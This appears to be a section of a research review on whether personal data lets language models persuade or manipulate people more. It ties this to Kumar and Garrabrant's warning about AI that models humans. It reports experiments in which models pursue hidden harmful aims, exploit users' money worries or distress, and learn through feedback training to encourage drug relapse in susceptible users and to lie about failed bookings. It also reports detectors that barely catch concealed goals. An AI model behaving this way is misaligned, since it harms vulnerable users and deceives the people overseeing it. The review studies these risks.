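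Two language-model projects compared personalised messages with both generic messages and messages tailored to a false profile. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the estimated effect of personalisation changed sign with the control, from 1.7 points against false profiles to −1.4 against generic messages, though neither estimate was significant. In the first donation study, personalised messages also did better only against those tailored to a false profile.

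The choice of control cannot fully explain why the experiments disagree. Even compared with generic messages, matching messages to people's motives has an effect about twenty times the 0.43 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. Much of the older research induced a motive just before showing the message, and 64% of the studies used students. Those differences could matter more than the choice of control.

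If a generic message is already very persuasive, personal data may add little. That would fit the contrast between Hackenburg and Margetts' strong generic messages and Matz, Teeny and colleagues' short generic travel ad.

The largest study provides some evidence against this explanation. The released chatbots mostly made stronger generic arguments than the open models, so they should have gained less from personal data. In pooled estimates, adding personal data to the prompt gained about 0.5 points for the released chatbots and 0.1 for the open models, though the difference could be chance (interval about −0.2 to +0.9). Better models may also be better at using personal data, which would hide any effect of the baseline. To separate the two, researchers would have to improve the generic message while keeping the same model.

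### Length, topic and strength of opinion

Personal data may help short arguments more than long ones. That would fit the large estimated gain in Salvi and colleagues' brief debates and the small one in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' nine-minute conversations. But personal data did not improve Hackenburg and Margetts' 200-word messages. No study has tested the idea directly. Costello and colleagues varied length only among tailored dialogues, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested 200-word messages but published the personalisation gain only for conversations.

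The topic may better explain the disagreement, since personal circumstances matter more for investments than for most political questions. However, Rahman and colleagues studied only stocks, and their experiment also differed from the political ones in its model, prompt and outcome.

Some experimenters varied the topic. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the estimated gain ranged from 1.6 points on digital privacy to −4.6 on China. Matz, Teeny and colleagues found a gain for a trip to Rome but not for trainers. The first experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gives a weaker hint that the topic matters. The average gain was close to zero in the first conversation, which used ten political positions with moderate public support, and 0.62 points in the second, which used hundreds of positions. That difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and the models also changed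 between the two conversations. It is also easy to find one such contrast when there are eleven estimates to choose from.

Salvi and colleagues grouped their topics by the strength of prior opinion. But the groups were too small, and matched debaters' own views too poorly, to show whether strength of opinion affects the gain from knowing the target.

### What researchers measured and what the model did

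The choice of outcome clearly matters, because in several experiments the results differed between outcomes measured in the same people. For example, personal context changed stock rankings but not interest in investing. However, personalisation does not always raise ratings of persuasiveness. In the second donation study, it increased donations but not ratings of the AI's posts. Measuring opinions instead of ratings would therefore not shrink every gain.

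A null result could also mean that the model ignored the data or used it badly. In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts stressed that they had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and said their result might be "a lower bound" for what language models can do. The later experiments with 19 models partly support this, since the estimate rose from below zero to 0.43 points, though that is still a small gain.

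Those experiments also varied how the AI used the data. For open models in the second experiment, personal data added about 0.9 points when a reward model chose the replies and 0.2 when it did not. This suggests that personal data is more useful when replies are better selected, but the interval for the difference just includes zero. The released chatbots also showed no such pattern.

The AI clearly adapted to people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment and in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, but this did not make its arguments more persuasive or its advice more welcome, so using personal data is not enough to produce a gain. Rahman and colleagues' AI used people's circumstances as reasons for its recommendation, which may be the more important difference between the experiments. Nobody has yet tested this by giving one AI the same kinds of facts about everyone and telling it to use them as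 reasons with some people and merely mention them to others.

### Which explanations hold up

Small samples explain most of the disagreement about opinions, since nearly all of those results are compatible with a gain of about half a point. Differences in the control message and the outcome measured explain some of the rest, and comparisons within single experiments support both explanations. The topic may explain the stock result. Explanations based on message length, strong prior opinions or a strong generic baseline are still guesses, as is the idea that better use of the data would produce much larger gains.

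These guesses are hard to test because comparing two gains takes more people than measuring one. To test whether personal data adds 0.43 points on one topic and nothing on another, researchers would need four groups, with and without data on each topic. At the same σ of 16 points, each group would need about 43,500 people, for a total of 174,000. Looking for a difference of 2 points would take only about 8,000 people in total, fewer than Hackenburg and Margetts recruited. An experiment of that size could test whether personalisation is much more useful for personal decisions, such as investments, than for political opinions.

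## Does the evidence show that richer models of people enable stronger manipulation?

The personalisation experiments measure how much a few facts about one person add to an argument's persuasiveness. *Thoughts on Human Models*, which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published in 2019, makes a much broader claim about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Many plans for making such AI safe have it learn a model of what people value or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this knowledge becomes dangerous if anything else goes wrong.

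An AI with a good psychological model of people can predict which mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its actions. That makes it easier for the AI to hide its activities, break into secure systems or manipulate people. Kumar and Garrabrant describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building an AI that understands people could produce one that manipulates them.

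They also argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has models of people. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its mass transit system. A design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good if the AI knows little about people, but an AI that has learned what inspectors approve of may produce a design that only looks good. It could do this without knowing anything about any particular inspector.

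The essay does not discuss personalised persuasion, and Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. Anyone who cites the personalisation experiments in support of their warning has to accept four claims:

1. Facts about a target give an AI a richer human model.
2. A richer human model makes an AI more persuasive.
3. Whatever makes an AI more persuasive also makes it better at manipulation.
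4. Withholding the knowledge would take away the power.

### Facts about one person and knowledge of people in general

Language models are trained on people's books, arguments and requests for advice, so they contain a great deal of information about people even when they have none about a particular target. In experiments that compare a personalised AI with a generic one, both versions have this information, and the generic version lacks only the facts about the target. If researchers tell the personalised version that the target is a retired nurse, it can combine that fact with general information about nurses, pensions and arguments over health spending. The experiments therefore cannot measure how persuasive either version would be without this general information.

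A profile may not even improve an AI's understanding of a person much. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then gave four language models the transcript and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second. In half the tests, the models also received the person's demographics, personality scores, moral values and life goals.

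The profiles made little difference to how accurate the models' predictions were. GPT-4o's predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.46 without a profile and 0.45 with one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.38 to 0.42. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points, because people's ratings moved by that much on average, in one direction or the other. With profiles, the four models had average errors between 14.3 and 15.9 points. They could partly predict who would move which way, but could hardly predict how a given conversation would change a given person's rating.

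These were older models, and they already had the whole conversation, which may have revealed most of what mattered about the person. A profile might be more useful to a persuader, which has to predict reactions to messages it has not yet sent. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that giving an AI more facts about a person automatically improves its understanding of them.

### Thin profiles and months of conversation

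In the largest set of experiments, personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. Results from smaller studies range from losses to large gains, and the clearest large gain came from an experiment on choosing stocks.

One good reply is that age, party and a few survey answers reveal little about a person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a more worrying model, which understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities and slowly shifts what they want. The paper calls this "preference laundering", because the system's objectives end up looking like the user's own wishes. It argues for this risk without running an experiment of its own. It relies partly on the work on ChatGPT adverts by Matz, Teeny and colleagues, who mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones.

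Nobody has tested whether an assistant with months of private conversations can use them to change its user's opinions. The two trials of assistants with memory lasted five days and four weeks, and neither showed whether memory helped the chatbot change anyone's views. The small effects of short profiles are weak evidence about what an assistant could do with months of conversations.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

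Even a large gain from personalisation would not show that an AI had manipulated anyone. A doctor who knows that a smoker has a new granddaughter might tell him that quitting would improve his chances of seeing her grow up. The doctor chose this argument to suit the smoker, but it is true and relevant, and the smoker can think it over and reject it. In Simon's terms, this is persuasion, because it gives someone reasons they can inspect.

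The same sentence can be part of a manipulative sales pitch. A salesman who knows that free patches would work as well might leave them out and mention the granddaughter to sell an expensive device for quitting. Everything he says could be true, but he uses a fact about the smoker to keep the smoker from making a comparison the smoker would want to make. One rough test is whether the listener would still find the argument convincing after learning why the speaker chose it and what the speaker left out.

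A campaign that sends every voter the same invented crime figure is manipulative even if it knows nothing about any of them, because it misrepresents the facts on which they base their decision. Knowing the target is therefore neither necessary for manipulation nor enough to make an argument manipulative. A gain from personalisation could come entirely from better honest reasons, and a study could find no gain because it compared two equally manipulative messages.

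The ability to persuade partly carries over to manipulation. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it argued against them, but only when it was free to make things up. When an AI isn't allowed to lie, skill at finding and presenting evidence helps it argue for the truth much more than for a falsehood.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. They explicitly told one version to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and told the other not to deceive people. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs, signed petitions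 or donated money.

On other subjects, the explicit instructions sometimes increased influence, making people more likely to strengthen a belief about an investment and to switch from one food supplement to another. So more manipulative language does not reliably mean more influence. The researchers therefore distinguish harm in the process, where manipulation undermines someone's reasoning whether or not it works, from harm in the outcome. Personal data could increase either harm without increasing the other.

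### Experiments with AI that hides its aims

Several researchers define manipulation by its hidden purpose, and give an AI a goal that the user doesn't know about. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to choose among four options in hypothetical situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. One option was best for the person described and the other three were harmful. A manipulative version of GPT-4o earned 100 imaginary points for steering people to a particular harmful option and none for the best one.

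In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to the manipulative agent and 13% after talking to a neutral one. In the financial situations, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agent. For the neutral agent, the article reports 28% in its results section but 36% in its abstract. Giving the manipulative agent a list of established psychological tactics did not increase these switches. In the emotional situations, 86% of people called the manipulative agent helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one.

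This is good evidence that a hidden goal can do harm, but it does not show that knowing the target contributed, because all the agents, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues did not vary knowledge of the target either, since their two versions differed in their instructions.

Shen and colleagues varied both the AI's hidden aim and whether it personalised its advice. The aim was harmful for some advice-seekers and beneficial for others. The personalised versions received a profile of the person and their first rating, and were told to use both without mentioning them. The generic versions were told not to use what they knew about the person. The table shows the average change in people's ratings, where a positive number is a shift towards the harmful aim.

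| Hidden aim | Generic AI | Personalised AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Beneficial | −2.77 | −0.36 |

When the AI had a harmful aim, personal data increased its influence by 0.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from −4 to +5 if the study's six groups were equal in size. When it had a beneficial aim, the personalised AI moved people 2.4 points less in the intended direction. Averaged over both aims, personalisation reduced the AI's influence by 0.9 points, with an interval from about −4 to +2.5.

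The AI did adapt to people. Two annotators read 17 of the conversations and rated personalisation at 3.8 out of 5 in the personalised versions and 2.0 in the generic ones. But only the personalised prompts included an instruction to make any manipulative tactic "clearly identifiable", which may have made the tactics more obvious and less effective. The experiment provides no sign that a profile makes manipulation much stronger, but it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

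A profile may have a clearer effect on what an AI says than on the listener. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to advise customers on everyday choices, first without a sales goal and then with instructions to promote the option they had not recommended. For example, an airline's assistant normally advised a customer to take a $420 refund instead of a $150 voucher. When instructed to promote the voucher, it told someone short of money to take the voucher because things were so tight.

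Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers measured how often a model used that sentence to argue for the promoted option or to apply pressure. They then calculated how much the sales goal raised that rate for the vulnerable customer and subtracted the increase for the other customer. Among the nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they understood little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew about it.

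Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries in this way. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit money worries than the matching statement about having enough money. Developers can therefore reduce this behaviour. The experiment shows that models will target a weakness they have just learned about, but it had no human customers, so it did not test whether doing so works better than an ordinary sales pitch.

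### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

In those experiments, someone told the AI to pursue a hidden goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how manipulation can develop without such an instruction. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, to earn approval from users, as a company might with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that the simulated users had liked.

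In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as the notes still distinguished the two groups.

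Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A chatbot that gives everyone good replies earns approval from 98% of users. One that tells the two groups apart and gives each the replies it approves of earns approval from everyone. Average approval rises by only two percentage points, but the susceptible users now get harmful replies every time.

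A small average gain from personalisation could hide the same pattern. If personal data made an AI 21.5 points more persuasive with 2% of people and no more persuasive with the other 98%, the average gain would be 0.43 points. Nothing in the political experiments suggests that this happened, but an average cannot rule it out. To learn whether personal data endangers vulnerable people, researchers have to look for large effects in small groups, which takes far more participants than measuring an average.

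Standard tests can miss this kind of targeting too. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored no worse than the original model on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For instance, a travel chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filtered data, it stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking.

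The travel chatbot could lie successfully without knowing anything about individual users, because none of them could see that the booking had failed. Only the therapy chatbot had to recognise its targets. Both cases resemble Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about inspectors, since the models learned to produce what people approved of instead of what was good for them.

The evidence is limited because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The experiments show that training can produce targeting if some users reward harmful replies and the model has information that helps identify them. They do not show how many real people would reward such replies, or how far a chatbot could influence them. Williams and colleagues argue that testing this on real users would be expensive and ethically difficult, which is clearly true of experiments that encourage people to take drugs.

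### What withholding personal data would achieve

Banning personal data from prompts would leave most of an AI's measured persuasive power intact. In the largest experiments, models without such data moved people by 8.5 points. In Shen and colleagues' study, the generic AI with a harmful aim moved people by 9.7. Users also supply personal information themselves, as the customer in the airline example did.

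Withholding data may do more to prevent targeting than to reduce average influence. Williams and colleagues point out that companies also train models on ratings from paid workers, about whom a model usually knows nothing. A model trained this way can still learn tricks that work on the typical rater, but it cannot learn to treat raters differently. A chatbot that can't tell who is vulnerable would have to give dangerous advice to everyone or to no one, and if everyone got it, somebody would probably notice.

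Telling people about the manipulation could reduce its effect much more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative messages, explained the tactics and revealed the AI's incentive. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim, compared with 15.3 points for people without the interface. The experiment did not vary what the AI knew about the participants. Some of the 12-point difference may reflect people's reluctance to admit that an AI they knew to be manipulative had changed their minds.

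Outside an experiment, a protective tool would first have to discover the hidden aim. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether a model was promoting an option because a business had instructed it to or was doing so without instructions. When the instructions also told the model to hide its goal, the detectors ranked an instructed reply above an uninstructed one only 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training raised this to 84% for models the detectors had not seen before. Such tools may therefore work best against concealment methods their makers have already encountered.

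These results count against relying on data protection alone to prevent manipulation, but not against Kumar and Garrabrant's broader claim, because every AI in these experiments had extensive general knowledge of people. That knowledge may be why the generic versions were so persuasive. They may instead have persuaded people mainly by producing many relevant facts about the subject, which requires knowledge of railways or taxes more than of psychology. These explanations are hard to separate, since an AI that picks the facts most likely to convince someone is also using a model of people.

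Removing general knowledge of people from an AI would have serious drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a useful task for an AI that knows nothing about what people want, and that even a task like designing a transit system reveals something about the people who will use it. People who supervise an AI closely also give it a chance to learn about them, so avoiding human models could require giving up some oversight.

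### An experiment on general knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a software-generated virtual world would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. To compare how persuasive the two are, researchers could have people write all the messages and let each AI choose which ones to show, because the first AI would not know any human language.

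For example, participants might choose between two transit plans for a fictional city, one clearly worse than the other. Researchers would write 40 true statements about the plans. An AI with the hidden aim of promoting the worse plan would then choose five statements for each participant to read. Three versions of the same system would differ only in what they had learned:

| Version | What it learned from | What it knows about this participant |
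|---|---|---|
| No human model | Simulated transit systems | Nothing |
| General human model | The same, plus earlier participants' reactions to the statements | Nothing |
| General model and personal data | The same as the general human model | Age, travel habits and stated reasons |

The difference between the first two rows would measure what general knowledge of people adds, and the difference between the last two would measure the gain from personalisation. Everyone would read five true statements, so the number of facts could not explain either difference.

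If the system led 30% of people to choose the worse plan without a model of people, and 40% with general knowledge of them, the experiment would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of detecting a further rise to 42% from personal data, it would need about 9,500 per group. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with the system promoting the better plan. If general knowledge of people helped about as much with either aim, that would support the claim that whatever improves persuasion also improves manipulation.

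A system that has learned how people react to 40 statements knows far less about them than a language model does. A closer but much more expensive test would train two language models from scratch on equal amounts of text, with most of the psychology, fiction, advice and argument removed from the second model's text. If both models knew the same facts about transit but the second was much worse at steering people towards the bad plan, this would be evidence for Kumar and Garrabrant's claim. The researchers would first have to check that the second model was worse at predicting what people think and do, since nearly all writing reveals something about the person who wrote it.
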